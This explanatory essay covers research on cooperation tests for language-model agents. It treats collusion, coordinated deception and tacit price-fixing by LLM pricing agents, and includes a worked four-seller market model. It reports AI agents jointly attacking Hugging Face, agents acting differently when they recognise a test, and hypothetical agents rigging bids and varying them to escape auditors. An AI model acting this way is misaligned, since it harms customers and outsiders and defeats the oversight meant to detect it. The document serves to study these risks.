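# How tests of cooperative skill in AI agents bear on collusion and coordinated deception

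## What do tests of cooperation measure, and what counts as collusion?

A language-model agent is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that takes actions over several steps, often with a memory and tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Companies now run many such agents side by side. Some belong to one owner and split up a large job, while others act for different owners as buyer and seller, or as competitors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of such groups into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents that share a goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where people do not want them to.

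Cooperative AI, the research field that studies these failures, concentrates on mixed-motive interactions. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* describes these as situations in which agents' objectives partly overlap and partly conflict. For example, two firms negotiating a supply contract both want a deal, but each wants better terms for itself. The standard simple example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they might get 3 points each; if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. The Tragedy of the Commons extends the problem to a group that overuses a shared resource.

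To test a language model on such a game, a researcher describes the rules and payoffs in a prompt, lets the model choose, often over many rounds, and counts how often it cooperates. The count is easy to produce and compare across models, but it is much less clear how it relates to how an agent behaves when doing real work.

### The case against whole-game scores

Cecilia Elena Tilli, an associate director at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, doubts that cooperative play in these games is a reason to expect cooperative behaviour outside them. Her essay for the foundation, *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, gives four reasons.

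The games are too simple for their results to carry over easily to real negotiations, few of which resemble a choice between two moves with known payoffs. But in a richer game, the score mixes willingness to cooperate with general reasoning ability. An agent that breaks a complicated fishing agreement may be greedy, or it may have lost track of the quota.

Framing also affects the results. Language models can make different choices when the story changes, for instance from a business meeting to a diplomatic dispute, even if the payoffs stay the same. Classic games are also well known. The Prisoner's Dilemma is almost certainly in a model's training text, so the model's answer may reflect what people have written about the game more than how it would act in an unfamiliar setting.

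Tilli's next concern is that the agents may not be pursuing their goals competently. A cooperative move is informative only if the agent could have worked out that defecting would serve its goals better. If it could not, the observer has mistaken an error for good character, which Tilli warns could lead to false reassurance.

Finally, models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. Tilli thinks this danger is especially large for simulated scenarios that look nothing like the settings where people currently deploy agents. A bare two-player dilemma bears very little resemblance to those settings.

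Of these reasons, the claim that agents pursue goals weakly has become less convincing. Tilli bases it on a 2024 study. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) gives the investigators' estimates that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents also got in one another's way, but it is no longer safe to assume in general that agents are bad at pursuing goals. The worry that agents recognize tests has become stronger, since a more capable model is presumably better at noticing that it is being tested. On balance, the case against whole-game scores still holds, but it now depends more on the concern that agents may act differently because they are being watched.

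### Measuring the constituent properties

Tilli instead proposes measuring the properties that produce cooperative behaviour. Her list of these properties grew out of a workshop at a 2025 summer retreat on cooperative AI and has five clusters. The table gives two properties from each.

| Cluster | Property | What a test would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | Altruism | Whether the agent benefits others at a material cost to itself |
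| | Positional preferences | Whether it objects to others' gains as such, out of spite or a wish to come out ahead |
| Modelling itself and others | Theory of mind | Whether it can infer what others believe, want and intend, and predict what they will do |
| | Trustworthiness assessment | Whether it can tell whom to trust |
| Communication and commitments | Credibility | Whether it can make others believe it, for instance by giving up options it would otherwise have |
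| | Deception | Whether it can disguise its actions, reasoning or objectives |
| Normative intelligence and behaviour | Normative competence | Whether it can perceive and reason about the norms in force |
| | Third-party sanctioning | Whether it upholds norms by penalising those who break them |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | Coalition assessment | How well it reasons about which group to join |
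| | Exploitability | How easily other agents can take advantage of it |

Credibility matters mainly because it makes commitment possible. A party commits by binding itself to a future action in a way that others can believe, and many mutually profitable deals fail because the parties cannot commit.

The programme needs experiments showing that a property changes what happens when agents interact, and tests measuring how far a given agent has that property. Tilli's example of such an experiment comes from Piatti and colleagues, who found that agents reached more sustainable outcomes when they considered the question "what if everybody does that?" Oesterheld and colleagues built such a test for decision theory, using a set of questions on hard cases. To predict how an agent's theory of mind will affect a marketplace, researchers need both an experiment linking theory of mind to marketplace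 outcomes and a measurement of that agent's theory of mind.

Small tasks let researchers test a single property in many different settings. If an agent keeps its promises in a scheduling exercise, a bargaining exercise and a shared coding project, the behaviour is probably not due to the wording of any one prompt. Small tasks also let researchers separate the property from general reasoning ability, and at least some can pass for ordinary work, which makes the agent less likely to recognise a test.

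The properties overlap. Credible communication depends heavily on modelling the listener, and how exploitable an agent is may depend on what it assumes about strangers. Tilli adds that an agent may show a property in one group but not in another. This seriously complicates testing for collusion, because an agent that keeps its word only to copies of itself would look trustworthy or treacherous depending on which partners the tester supplied. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a conference version of the proposal, therefore adds interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents, to the individual properties that a tester can observe in isolation.

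### Capability, propensity and dual use

Many entries on the list can refer to either a capability, which is what an agent can do when instructed, or a propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has several options. Tilli's example is deception. A model that writes a persuasive lie when a user asks it to play a swindler has the capability. Whether it lies to a customer when the truth would lose the sale, with no instructions about lying, depends on its propensity. An experimenter tests capability by telling the agent what to do and seeing how well it does it, and propensity by leaving the choice open and seeing what the agent does.

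The two also differ in how long a result stays valid. Tilli expects that the propensities of current models mostly reflect fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers make a model helpful and harmless. Agents trained for other purposes may behave quite differently, so a finding that today's models seldom deceive their partners may not apply to them.

The distinction matters because many of the capabilities are dual-use, meaning that the same skill serves beneficial and harmful ends. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, warns that capabilities that make AI systems better at cooperating may also make them more dangerous. The field does not yet have measures that can separate desirable from undesirable uses of a capability, and the foundation's call for research proposals, *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*,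 says the foundation would especially value them.

Propensities are no easier to sort into good and bad. The companion call, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, gives the example of punitiveness, which can sustain cooperation in one context and feed a conflict in another. An unconditionally nice agent, which always cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, is easy to exploit, and few owners would deploy it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Agents* makes the same point by asking students to choose an assistant for themselves, since most people would pick one that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first. The unit also describes the formal definition of a cooperative agent as an ongoing area of research.

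Tilli takes no position on whether any property on her list is desirable. She writes that this depends on the agent's other properties and on where it is deployed. For some properties, she adds, the commercial incentives are so strong that the useful question is how to live with agents that have them. A high score on the list therefore describes an agent's properties, and treating it as a sign of safety requires a separate judgement.

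She also concedes that the approach may be sensitive to how the list is drawn up. If researchers have neglected, misunderstood or badly defined a key property, past analysis may become obsolete. Whole-game simulations are still useful as a check. A researcher predicts from the measured properties how a group of agents will fare in a scenario, then runs the scenario to test the prediction. The concession is important because an agent could score well on every listed property and still cause harm through one that nobody thought to list, and only an experiment with several agents together would be likely to reveal this.

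### Collusion as a matter of payoffs

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems, but this definition doesn't specify who must not want it. A post on the forum LessWrong has the cynical title *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*. A usable test has to rely on something an experimenter can observe.

The most developed attempt to define collusion is *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott et al., 2023). It starts from a common understanding of collusion as a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at the expense of others. It drops secrecy because the harm is the same whether or not the agreement is secret, and drops intention to avoid presuming that artificial systems have any. This leaves a definition based on the effect on payoffs.

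Their definition compares two ways in which a whole set of agents might behave. Call the baseline π and the alternative π′, where each specifies a policy, a rule for choosing actions, for every agent. Write U(π) for the payoff that an agent can expect under π. Take a group of at least two colluders and a separate group of at least one victim. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

- U(π′) > U(π) for every colluder, and
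- U(π′) < U(π) for every victim.

It is strongly collusive if both π and π′ are also Nash equilibria, meaning no agent could do better by changing its policy while the others keep theirs.

Suppose two sellers compete for one buyer. Under competition, each seller earns 10 and the buyer gets a benefit worth 40. If both sellers raise their prices, each earns 15 and the buyer's benefit falls to 25. The high prices are weakly collusive relative to competition. Whether they are strongly collusive depends on what happens to a seller who undercuts the other. In a single sale, that seller might earn 18, so the high prices are not an equilibrium and the arrangement is fragile. If the sellers meet every day and each responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, undercutting may cost more than it brings in, and the high prices can then hold without a contract.

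Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, find the definition unsuitable for language-model agents. It assumes that each agent's payoff is known, but it is unclear whether language models have coherent preferences. In the Hugging Face attack, no agent was obviously better or worse off, and the company that was harmed was not a player. The definition's fixed roles are also a poor fit, since an agent may collude at one moment and lose out the next. They also want the definition to require communication, without which they would call the agents' behaviour mere coordination. They define collusion as two or more agents communicating and then taking actions that an external party, such as the platform operator, classes as harmful. Ideally, they would also require that the communication caused the harmful action, so that deleting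 the message would have prevented it. Checking this means rerunning events without the message, which is often impossible, so they settle for a correlation between the communication and the harmful action.

The objection about preferences is correct for utilities, but it weakens the payoff idea less than it first appears. An experimenter can measure payoffs from outside, as profit, task score or money lost by a customer, without knowing what the agent values. The losers can also include any outsider, meaning anyone outside the group who is affected by its conduct, including the operator. Collusion is then coordination that benefits the members of a group, the coalition, at the expense of outsiders or of the purpose the agents were given. For example, if two agents told to review each other's code approve everything unread, both finish early but their owner gets unreviewed code.

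Choosing the baseline, π, is a harder problem. The LessWrong post describes a hypothetical AI agent that tries to hack a data centre. A monitoring system reports the attempt to a human auditor, who shuts the agent down. Judged by payoffs alone, the monitor and the auditor have colluded against the agent, because they gain and it loses. If the baseline is instead the conduct that the operator assigned, reporting is not collusion, and a monitor that kept quiet for the agent's sake would depart from the baseline. The formula can measure who gained and who lost relative to π, but somebody has to choose π, and doing so means judging which cooperation is legitimate. The competitive price is a natural candidate in a market, but there may be no obvious one for a mixed team of agents with a loosely worded task.

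Other writers make secrecy part of the definition. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) requires that agents secretly coordinate in ways that deviate from the designer's intended rules, and a commenter on the LessWrong post holds that collusion just means a secret agreement. This view has some merit, because as long as humans are more powerful than AI systems, the most frightening kinds of unwanted coordination would have to stay hidden. But it would exclude the Hugging Face attack, in which several hundred agents jointly attacked a third party. According to the LessWrong discussion, the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents reasoned about evading detection by humans. A definition that leaves out such an attack is too narrow. Secrecy affects how hard collusion is to catch, and is better recorded separately.

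### Explicit collusion, tacit collusion and coordinated deception

Collusion is explicit when the parties communicate to reach it, as when two sellers exchange messages and settle on a price. It is tacit when they reach it by observing and responding to one another's actions, without messages or an agreement. Tacit collusion may have occurred among German petrol stations, many of which adopted adaptive pricing software from 2017. Hammond and colleagues report a study in which, in markets with two competitors, margins rose by 28% after adoption. They read this as strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted their strategies to collude.

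For AI agents, the line between the two forms may blur. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents may communicate in ways very unlike human communication. Rose and colleagues require communication for collusion, but they count observing another agent's past actions as indirect communication, so their definition includes tacit collusion. Another case fits neither form. Two sellers' agents may run on the same underlying model and arrive at the same high price because they reason alike. Neither agent has responded to the other, so this is not tacit collusion in the strict sense, although the buyer pays just as much.

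In coordinated deception, two or more agents act together to give an outsider a false belief. For example, two sales agents might both tell a customer that stock is running out when the warehouse is full. If the customer overpays as a result, the agents have also colluded. Either can happen without the other. Sellers who match each other's published prices may keep them high for years without anyone stating a falsehood, and friends who plan a surprise party deceive the guest of honour without harming them. An experiment on prices therefore has to measure who gained and who lost, and one on joint deception has to establish what the outsider came to believe.

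## Why do the same skills serve both cooperation and collusion?

Agents that want to act as a group face much the same obstacles whatever their goal. Each member has to guess what the others will do, have a reason to rely on them, and know which plan they are all following. This is true of fishing crews that want to save a lake from overfishing and of sellers that want to stop undercutting one another. Theory of mind, commitment and communication, three skills on Tilli's list, help remove these obstacles.

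### Theory of mind

Theory of mind lets an agent predict, before it acts, how another party will respond. Suppose two hauliers' scheduling agents share a loading dock, and both want the first slot of the day. One infers from the other's bookings that the other company's cargo is frozen fish, which cannot wait. It takes the second slot without being asked, and neither company loses a load.

The same kind of inference can serve a bid-rigging ring. Suppose two contractors' agents take turns winning public road contracts. The agent whose turn it is to lose must bid above its partner, so it has to predict the partner's bid. It also has to consider the auditor who will read the bids. Losing bids that were always exactly 10% higher would look odd, so the agent varies the gap. Predicting what an auditor will notice takes much the same skill as predicting what a haulier needs.

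*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes theory of mind as having mental states about other mental states, such as beliefs about beliefs. Deception depends on theory of mind because a deceiver intends to give someone a false belief. Ward also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice. On Grice's account, sincere speech depends on theory of mind too, because a speaker intends the listener to recognise the speaker's aim. If Grice was right, developers would find it hard to remove an agent's ability to deceive without damaging its ability to communicate.

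According to *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025), models with better theory of mind could simulate human behaviour more accurately for social scientists, but they could also deceive users in a more targeted way, exploit other agents, or collude with them.

More insight can leave a group worse off. Suppose two players know they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Neither has a reason to cooperate in round ten, since nothing follows it. If both see this, neither has a reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start. Players who think only a step or two ahead may cooperate for most of the game, while players who follow the whole chain, and expect each other to follow it, defect from the first round. The same argument applies to a price-fixing ring with a known end date.

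### Commitment

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, understanding the other player doesn't help, because each player understands that the other does better by defecting. Commitment can solve this problem if one player can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. With the payoffs given earlier, the other player then gets 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. Buyers and sellers who don't know each other do something similar when the buyer pays into an escrow account that releases the money on delivery.

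Threats work the same way. An agent that has copied a company's customer records might demand money to keep them private. The company may refuse to pay if it thinks the agent would gain nothing by publishing them. It has a much stronger reason to pay if the agent can bind itself to publish unless the money arrives. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes threats and extortion as the harmful side of commitment. It also warns of a commitment race, in which each party tries to bind itself before the other does. For example, when two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, each wants the other to swerve. One driver can make the other swerve by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but if both do this at the same time, they crash.

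Rival sellers usually can't make a threat believable by putting money in escrow or removing their own ability to back down, so they have to make the threat worth carrying out. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, sets two conditions for retaliation to deter a seller from cutting its price. The retaliation must cost that seller more than it gained from the cut, and the other sellers must find it in their own interest to retaliate once the cut has happened.

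An agent that cares only about the present makes a poor partner in collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) read the reasoning that their pricing agents wrote out. It suggested that a patient agent had less reason to keep prices high when its short-sighted rival could not commit to punishing it later. The short-sighted agent would also make a poor member of a fishing agreement. The Cooperative AI Foundation points out that social norms depend on sanctions and would not work among agents that could not punish anyone.

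### Communication

Even agents that understand and trust each other may fail to coordinate if more than one plan would work. For example, two agents that manage linked databases might have to convert them to a new format on the same day. Saturday and Sunday are equally good, but converting one database on each day would break the link. One message proposing Saturday is enough to solve the problem. The listener has no reason to doubt it, because a speaker who expects the listener to choose Saturday will want to choose Saturday too.

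Talk is less useful when interests conflict. A buyer's agent that says it cannot pay more than 50 would say the same if it could pay 80, and the seller knows this. Members of a price-fixing ring have interests that only partly conflict. They all prefer high prices to a price war, but each would like a larger share of the sales. A message such as "let us all charge 2" can still help them, because they may be willing to accept any of a wide range of prices and only lack a way to pick one. According to Ivaldi and colleagues, economic theory can identify the collusive outcomes that are possible in an industry, but it is little help in predicting which of them, if any, the sellers will reach.

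### A market with four sellers

A small market shows how much each skill contributes. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) set it up to study pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) increases the sellers from two to four and uses language-model agents to run them.

Each seller offers one product, which costs 1 per unit to supply. All four set their prices at the same moment, round after round. The share of potential buyers who choose seller i is

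qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + exp((a − p₃)/μ) + exp((a − p₄)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

Here pᵢ is the seller's price and a is product quality, which is 2 for every product. μ, set at 0.25, measures how different the products seem to buyers. If it were close to zero, nearly everyone would buy from the cheapest seller. The appeal of buying nothing is a₀, which is 0, so the last term equals 1. Economists call this logit demand. A seller's profit in a round is (pᵢ − 1)qᵢ.

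When the sellers compete, they end up at a price of 1.331, where none can gain by changing its price alone. Each seller's term in the formula is then about 14.5 and the denominator is about 59, so each seller serves 24.6% of the buyers and earns 0.0815. Only 1.7% of buyers go without.

The four sellers earn the highest total profit at the joint-monopoly price of 2.054. At this price each seller's term drops to about 0.81, below the 1 for buying nothing, and nearly a quarter of the buyers leave the market. The others pay so much more that each seller earns 0.2011, about two and a half times as much as before.

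High prices also give each seller a reason to cheat. Lee calculates that a seller who cuts its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.054 raises its profit to 0.34 and leaves each rival with 0.08. With a slightly smaller cut, to about 1.60, the seller serves 59% of all buyers and earns 0.355. Cheating is more profitable than colluding, and colluding is more profitable than competing, so the high price would not hold in a single round. Keppo and colleagues find the same order of profits in a two-seller market with a simpler demand formula.

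### When the high price holds

Repetition changes the calculation because the other sellers can respond. A seller earns a profit of D by cheating, C by colluding and N when everyone competes. Suppose the others use a grim trigger, which means they answer any price cut by competing in every later round. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is what a profit of 1 in the next round is worth to a seller today. More patient sellers have a higher δ.

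A seller that keeps to the high price earns

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ)

A seller that cheats earns D once and N in every later round, which adds up to

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ)

The high price holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

With the figures for four sellers, the threshold is (0.355 − 0.201)/(0.355 − 0.0815), or about 0.56. Calvano and colleagues put it at about 0.4 for their original two-seller market, and the formula gives nearly the same figure. More sellers make the high price harder to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues explain why for identical products, where the threshold is 1 − 1/n with n sellers. As n grows, each seller has a smaller share of the collusive profit to protect and more customers to win from its rivals by undercutting them.

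A threshold of 0.56 is easy to meet. If sellers discount the future only because they could earn interest, the threshold corresponds to an interest rate of about 78% per round. Almost any firm whose software changes prices daily is patient enough. The main obstacles for such firms are potential new competitors and, among existing sellers, the problems that the three skills solve.

The first skill needed is theory of mind, because the punishment deters only a seller that foresees it. A seller that doesn't predict its rivals' response sees only that 0.355 is more than 0.201. The rivals also have to notice the price cut and recognise it as cheating. If they take T rounds to respond, the cheat collects D in each of those rounds, and the threshold rises to 0.56^(1/T), which is about 0.89 for a delay of five rounds.

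Commitment also affects the threshold. If a seller thinks the others are equally likely to carry out the punishment or to go on as if nothing had happened, the threshold rises from 0.56 to about 0.72. This doubt is reasonable, because permanent competition hurts the punishers as much as the cheat. Each punisher earns 0.0815 per round when it could earn 0.2011.

If the sellers can talk, the cheat may apologise and propose a fresh start, and all four would gain by accepting. A seller that expects this has less to fear from cheating. Good communication can therefore weaken a commitment, and skills that help separately may interfere with each other. A shorter punishment is one solution. At a discount factor of 0.95, which Calvano and colleagues used, the cheat loses about 0.22 over two rounds of competition, more than the 0.15 it gained. The algorithms in their experiments learned punishments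 of limited length.

Communication matters because the joint-monopoly price of 2.054 is only one of many prices the sellers could sustain. The threshold is about 0.46 at a price of 1.90 and about 0.33 at 1.70, so sellers patient enough to sustain 2.054 could also sustain either of these, and all three prices are more profitable than competing. But a seller that charges 1.70 because it thinks that is the common price will appear to be cheating to three others that charge 2.054. A single message could prevent the misunderstanding. Without messages, the sellers have to find a common price by watching one another, as Lee's agents did.

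### Adding the customers

The condition for δ does not refer to the people who buy the products. Consumer surplus measures the value they get from the products beyond what they pay. In this market, it equals μ times the natural logarithm of the denominator in the demand formula. It is 0.25 × ln 59, or about 1.02, under competition and 0.25 × ln 4.22, or about 0.36, at the joint-monopoly price. With nothing on sale, it would be zero.

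| Per round | All four compete | Joint-monopoly price |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.331 | 2.054 |
| Buyers who buy nothing | 1.7% | 23.7% |
| Profit per seller | 0.0815 | 0.2011 |
| Total profit | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Consumer surplus | 1.02 | 0.36 |
| Total profit plus consumer surplus | 1.35 | 1.16 |

The sellers gain 0.48 and the buyers lose 0.66. The difference of 0.18 goes to nobody. It comes mostly from sales that no longer take place, because some buyers who would have paid more than the product's cost won't pay 2.054.

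Suppose a researcher uses this market as a test of cooperation and scores it like a Prisoner's Dilemma, by adding up the four sellers' payoffs. The total rises from 0.33 to 0.80, the highest the sellers can reach by charging a common price, and the researcher would count this as a great success. Lee's collusion index measures profits on a scale where competition is 0 and joint monopoly is 1, and a test of cooperation could use the same scale and call it a cooperation score.

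The payoff definition by Foxabbott and colleagues has the same weakness if the tester applies it carelessly. It requires at least one victim among the agents in the game. In this market, the buyers are a formula and make no strategic choices. If the tester leaves them out and counts only the sellers as agents, there is no victim, so the sellers' behavior does not qualify as collusion.

However, high prices alone do not prove that the sellers have any of the three skills. Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of reward and punishment. Calvano and colleagues insist on this because sellers may also charge too much by mistake. In an earlier simulation they discuss, algorithms with no memory of past actions, and so no way to punish anyone, still kept output low and prices high. Buyers lose just as much from such a mistake, but a tester who wants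 to learn about the agents' skills also has to find out what happens when one seller cuts its price.

### Who is left out of the score?

These calculations support the view that cooperation and collusion draw on the same skills, which help a group reach an outcome its members prefer. Whether this counts as cooperation or collusion depends on how the outcome affects everyone else, so a score that leaves out those effects cannot distinguish the two.

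The profits in the market example could also describe four factories on a river, where each saves money by dumping its waste but suffers when the others dump theirs. A factory earns 0.355 if it dumps while the others filter, each earns 0.2011 if all filter, and each earns 0.0815 if all dump. To keep filtering, the factories need the same patience as the sellers, and they need to spot a cheat, believe in the punishment and agree on a standard. Their agreement benefits the towns downstream, but an observer who had only the three profit figures could not tell it from price-fixing.

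The Cooperative AI Foundation takes a similar view. In its course, it describes essentially every capability that gives an agent influence over others as dual-use, and denies that there is a clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion. On this view, a tester has to decide whose interests to count, because defining a skill more carefully cannot make it safe.

One could object that this account is too even-handed, because some skills help cooperation more than collusion. Honest disclosure that others can verify may be one of them. If a seller's agent can prove how many units it has in stock, it can reassure a worried customer. Two sales agents that wanted to fake a shortage could not use the same proof, and customers who came to expect proof would stop believing them, because an agent with a real shortage could easily prove it.

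I find no reason in the market example to reject this for deception, where the harm depends on a false belief.

Price collusion is different because it does not require anyone to hold a false belief. In the four-seller market, buyers can see every price but still lose 0.66, because their only other option is to buy nothing.

Disclosure between sellers can help them collude. Ivaldi and colleagues describe two sellers who see only their own sales, in a market where demand sometimes vanishes for a round. A seller with no customers cannot tell whether its rival has cheated or demand has vanished. To deter cheating, the two have to fight a price war after every bad round, even when neither has cheated. If demand vanishes more than half the time, they cannot sustain the collusive price, however patient they are. Honest, verifiable reports of each other's prices would remove the problem. Keppo and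 colleagues make a related point about unequal access to data, since a seller that cannot reliably detect cheating cannot credibly threaten to punish it.

Whether disclosure helps collusion therefore depends on what is disclosed, when, and to whom. Ivaldi and colleagues note that figures for individual firms make it easier to spot a cheat than industry totals do, and that even detailed figures may be of little use to a price-fixing ring if they arrive late. An agent that proves the quality of its product to a customer, or shows its instructions to a regulator, informs people who might otherwise lose out, whereas one that sends today's prices and sales to its rivals helps them police one another. Developers who want to strengthen only the beneficial skills would have to control who receives the information as well as whether it is true.

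Even a promise to customers can hurt them. Many shops promise to match any lower price customers find elsewhere. The promise is honest and public, and customers can hold the shop to it. But rivals also learn from it that they would gain very little by cutting their prices. If one of four sellers cut its price to 1.60 and the other three automatically matched it within the same round, the first seller would earn about 0.14, compared with 0.20 for leaving its price alone. No seller would then profit from undercutting the others, however impatient it was.

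## How is tacit price collusion between language-model agents tested, and what has been found?

Firms have begun to let language models make pricing decisions. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) names Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among the recent adopters of generative AI pricing tools. The paper's experiment, run in the winter of 2023–24 and since extended to newer models, set the pattern for most later tests of whether such agents keep prices high without an agreement.

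### The standard test

The test uses the repeated market described earlier, in which two or more sellers each leave their pricing to a separate agent. After every round, each agent sees what everyone charged and its own sales and profit. It never sees the demand formula, and it cannot send messages. The researchers instruct it only to earn as much as possible for its user in the long run. They don't mention retaliation, price wars, or the fact that its rivals are also software.

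A language model has no memory between calls, so Fish and colleagues included in each prompt the results of the last 100 rounds and the plans and insights the agent wrote in the previous round. Each run lasted 300 rounds, and the last 50 counted towards the result. Before these runs, they tested candidate models as lone sellers and chose GPT-4, which did best, because testing a model that cannot find a good price without competitors would reveal little about competition.

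To place markets on the scale from competition (0) to joint monopoly (1), Lee calculates the collusion index

Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the average profit per seller, πᴺ is the profit when all sellers compete and πᴹ is the profit at the joint-monopoly price.

A profit index alone can mislead, because profits can be low when prices are too high or too low. Suppose all four sellers in Lee's market charge 3.00. Most buyers leave, each seller earns 0.034, and the index is −0.40. Profits and the index would be the same if all four charged about 1.14, which is below the competitive price of 1.33. But consumer surplus would be 1.21 at that price, compared with 0.02 at 3.00. Lee therefore adds a price index, which uses prices instead of profits in the same formula. It is 2.3 when sellers charge 3.00 and about −0.3 when they charge 1.14.

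### GPT-4 and the wording of the prompt

Fish and colleagues ran 42 markets with two sellers each, half with a profit prompt and half with an undercutting prompt. The prompts differed only in their last lines. The profit prompt repeated the goal and added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt encouraged experiments with risky or aggressive prices and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

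With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.93. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive one. Prices were much higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the joint-monopoly price, and total profits were close to the maximum. When the researchers asked, agents with the profit prompt consistently answered that a lower price usually sells more, so the undercutting prompt had not given the agents new information about demand.

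This is difficult for regulators because a shop owner does nothing improper by telling an agent not to undermine profitability, and an inspector who read the instruction would probably find nothing wrong with it. Fish and colleagues later repeated the GPT-4 experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting and again found high prices.

To find out why, Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans for mentions of a price war. They found 239 among 88,419 sentences, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. Because the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its choice, they also rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose again. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had the first time. When they inserted text about undercutting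 instead, prices fell.

The implants show that text about price wars can raise prices, but not how much of the original markup came from such text. Only about one sentence in 370 mentioned price wars, so the agents may often have kept prices high for other reasons.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the two-seller experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but prices were lower overall. With the profit prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, and about 5% of runs ended above the joint-monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive one. The effect of wording was therefore replicated in a second model, but the finding that both prompts produce high prices was not.

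### Four models in the same market

Lee ran the four-seller market with the cheapest current models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Each model used its lowest available reasoning setting and received a shortened version of the profit prompt with a record of the last 20 rounds. The table gives the results when all four sellers used the same model, averaged over the last 50 of 200 rounds in 20 runs. A run counts as settled if prices hardly changed in those 50 rounds.

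| Model used by all four sellers | Profit index | Price index | Average price | Runs that settled | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 0.80 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 | 0.50 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 1.33 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 | 0.86 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 1.78 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 | 0.29 |

The Claude sellers behaved most like a textbook cartel. They usually settled on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 10 to 15 rounds and stayed there. In half of the DeepSeek runs, the sellers undercut one another a cent at a time until they were near the competitive price, and in the other half they stopped at a higher price.

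In 14 of the GPT market's 20 runs, prices drifted to around 3.00, far above the joint-monopoly price, and in two others they fell below cost. Someone who saw only the profit index would think the market was competitive. Buyers ended up worse off than under a cartel, whose price would leave them a surplus of 0.36, and the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. If collusion has to benefit the group's members, this was not collusion, and a regulator who checked only for collusion would miss the harm to buyers.

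Lee concludes that the propensity to collude is a fixed characteristic of the model. The differences between the models are large, but an experiment with one prompt, one market and almost no reasoning doesn't show that the propensity is fixed. Fish and colleagues, for example, changed GPT-4's prices by rewriting two sentences in its prompt.

### Coordination or poor search?

The main objection to these experiments is that the high prices may result from poor search rather than collusion, a possibility Calvano and colleagues had already raised. A seller might try a few prices, find one that earns a decent profit and stop looking, without discovering that a lower price would earn more. If so, sellers should compete harder as models improve, but if they are keeping prices high strategically, they may become more effective at it.

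Some of Lee's runs fit the objection well. In four of the 20 Gemini runs, all four sellers kept their opening price of 3.00 and earned 0.034 each. Any one of them could have earned about 0.54 in the next round by cutting its price to 1.80, and all four would have earned more if they had moved down to 2.05 together. Yet the agents described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no seller had reason to leave. The GPT sellers' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the others' prices. Lee does not report testing any of the four models as a lone seller, which would have shown whether it could find a good price.

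The comparison of two prompts by Fish and colleagues is also inconclusive. The undercutting prompt both mentioned lower prices and encouraged experiments, so prices could have been lower simply because the agents searched more.

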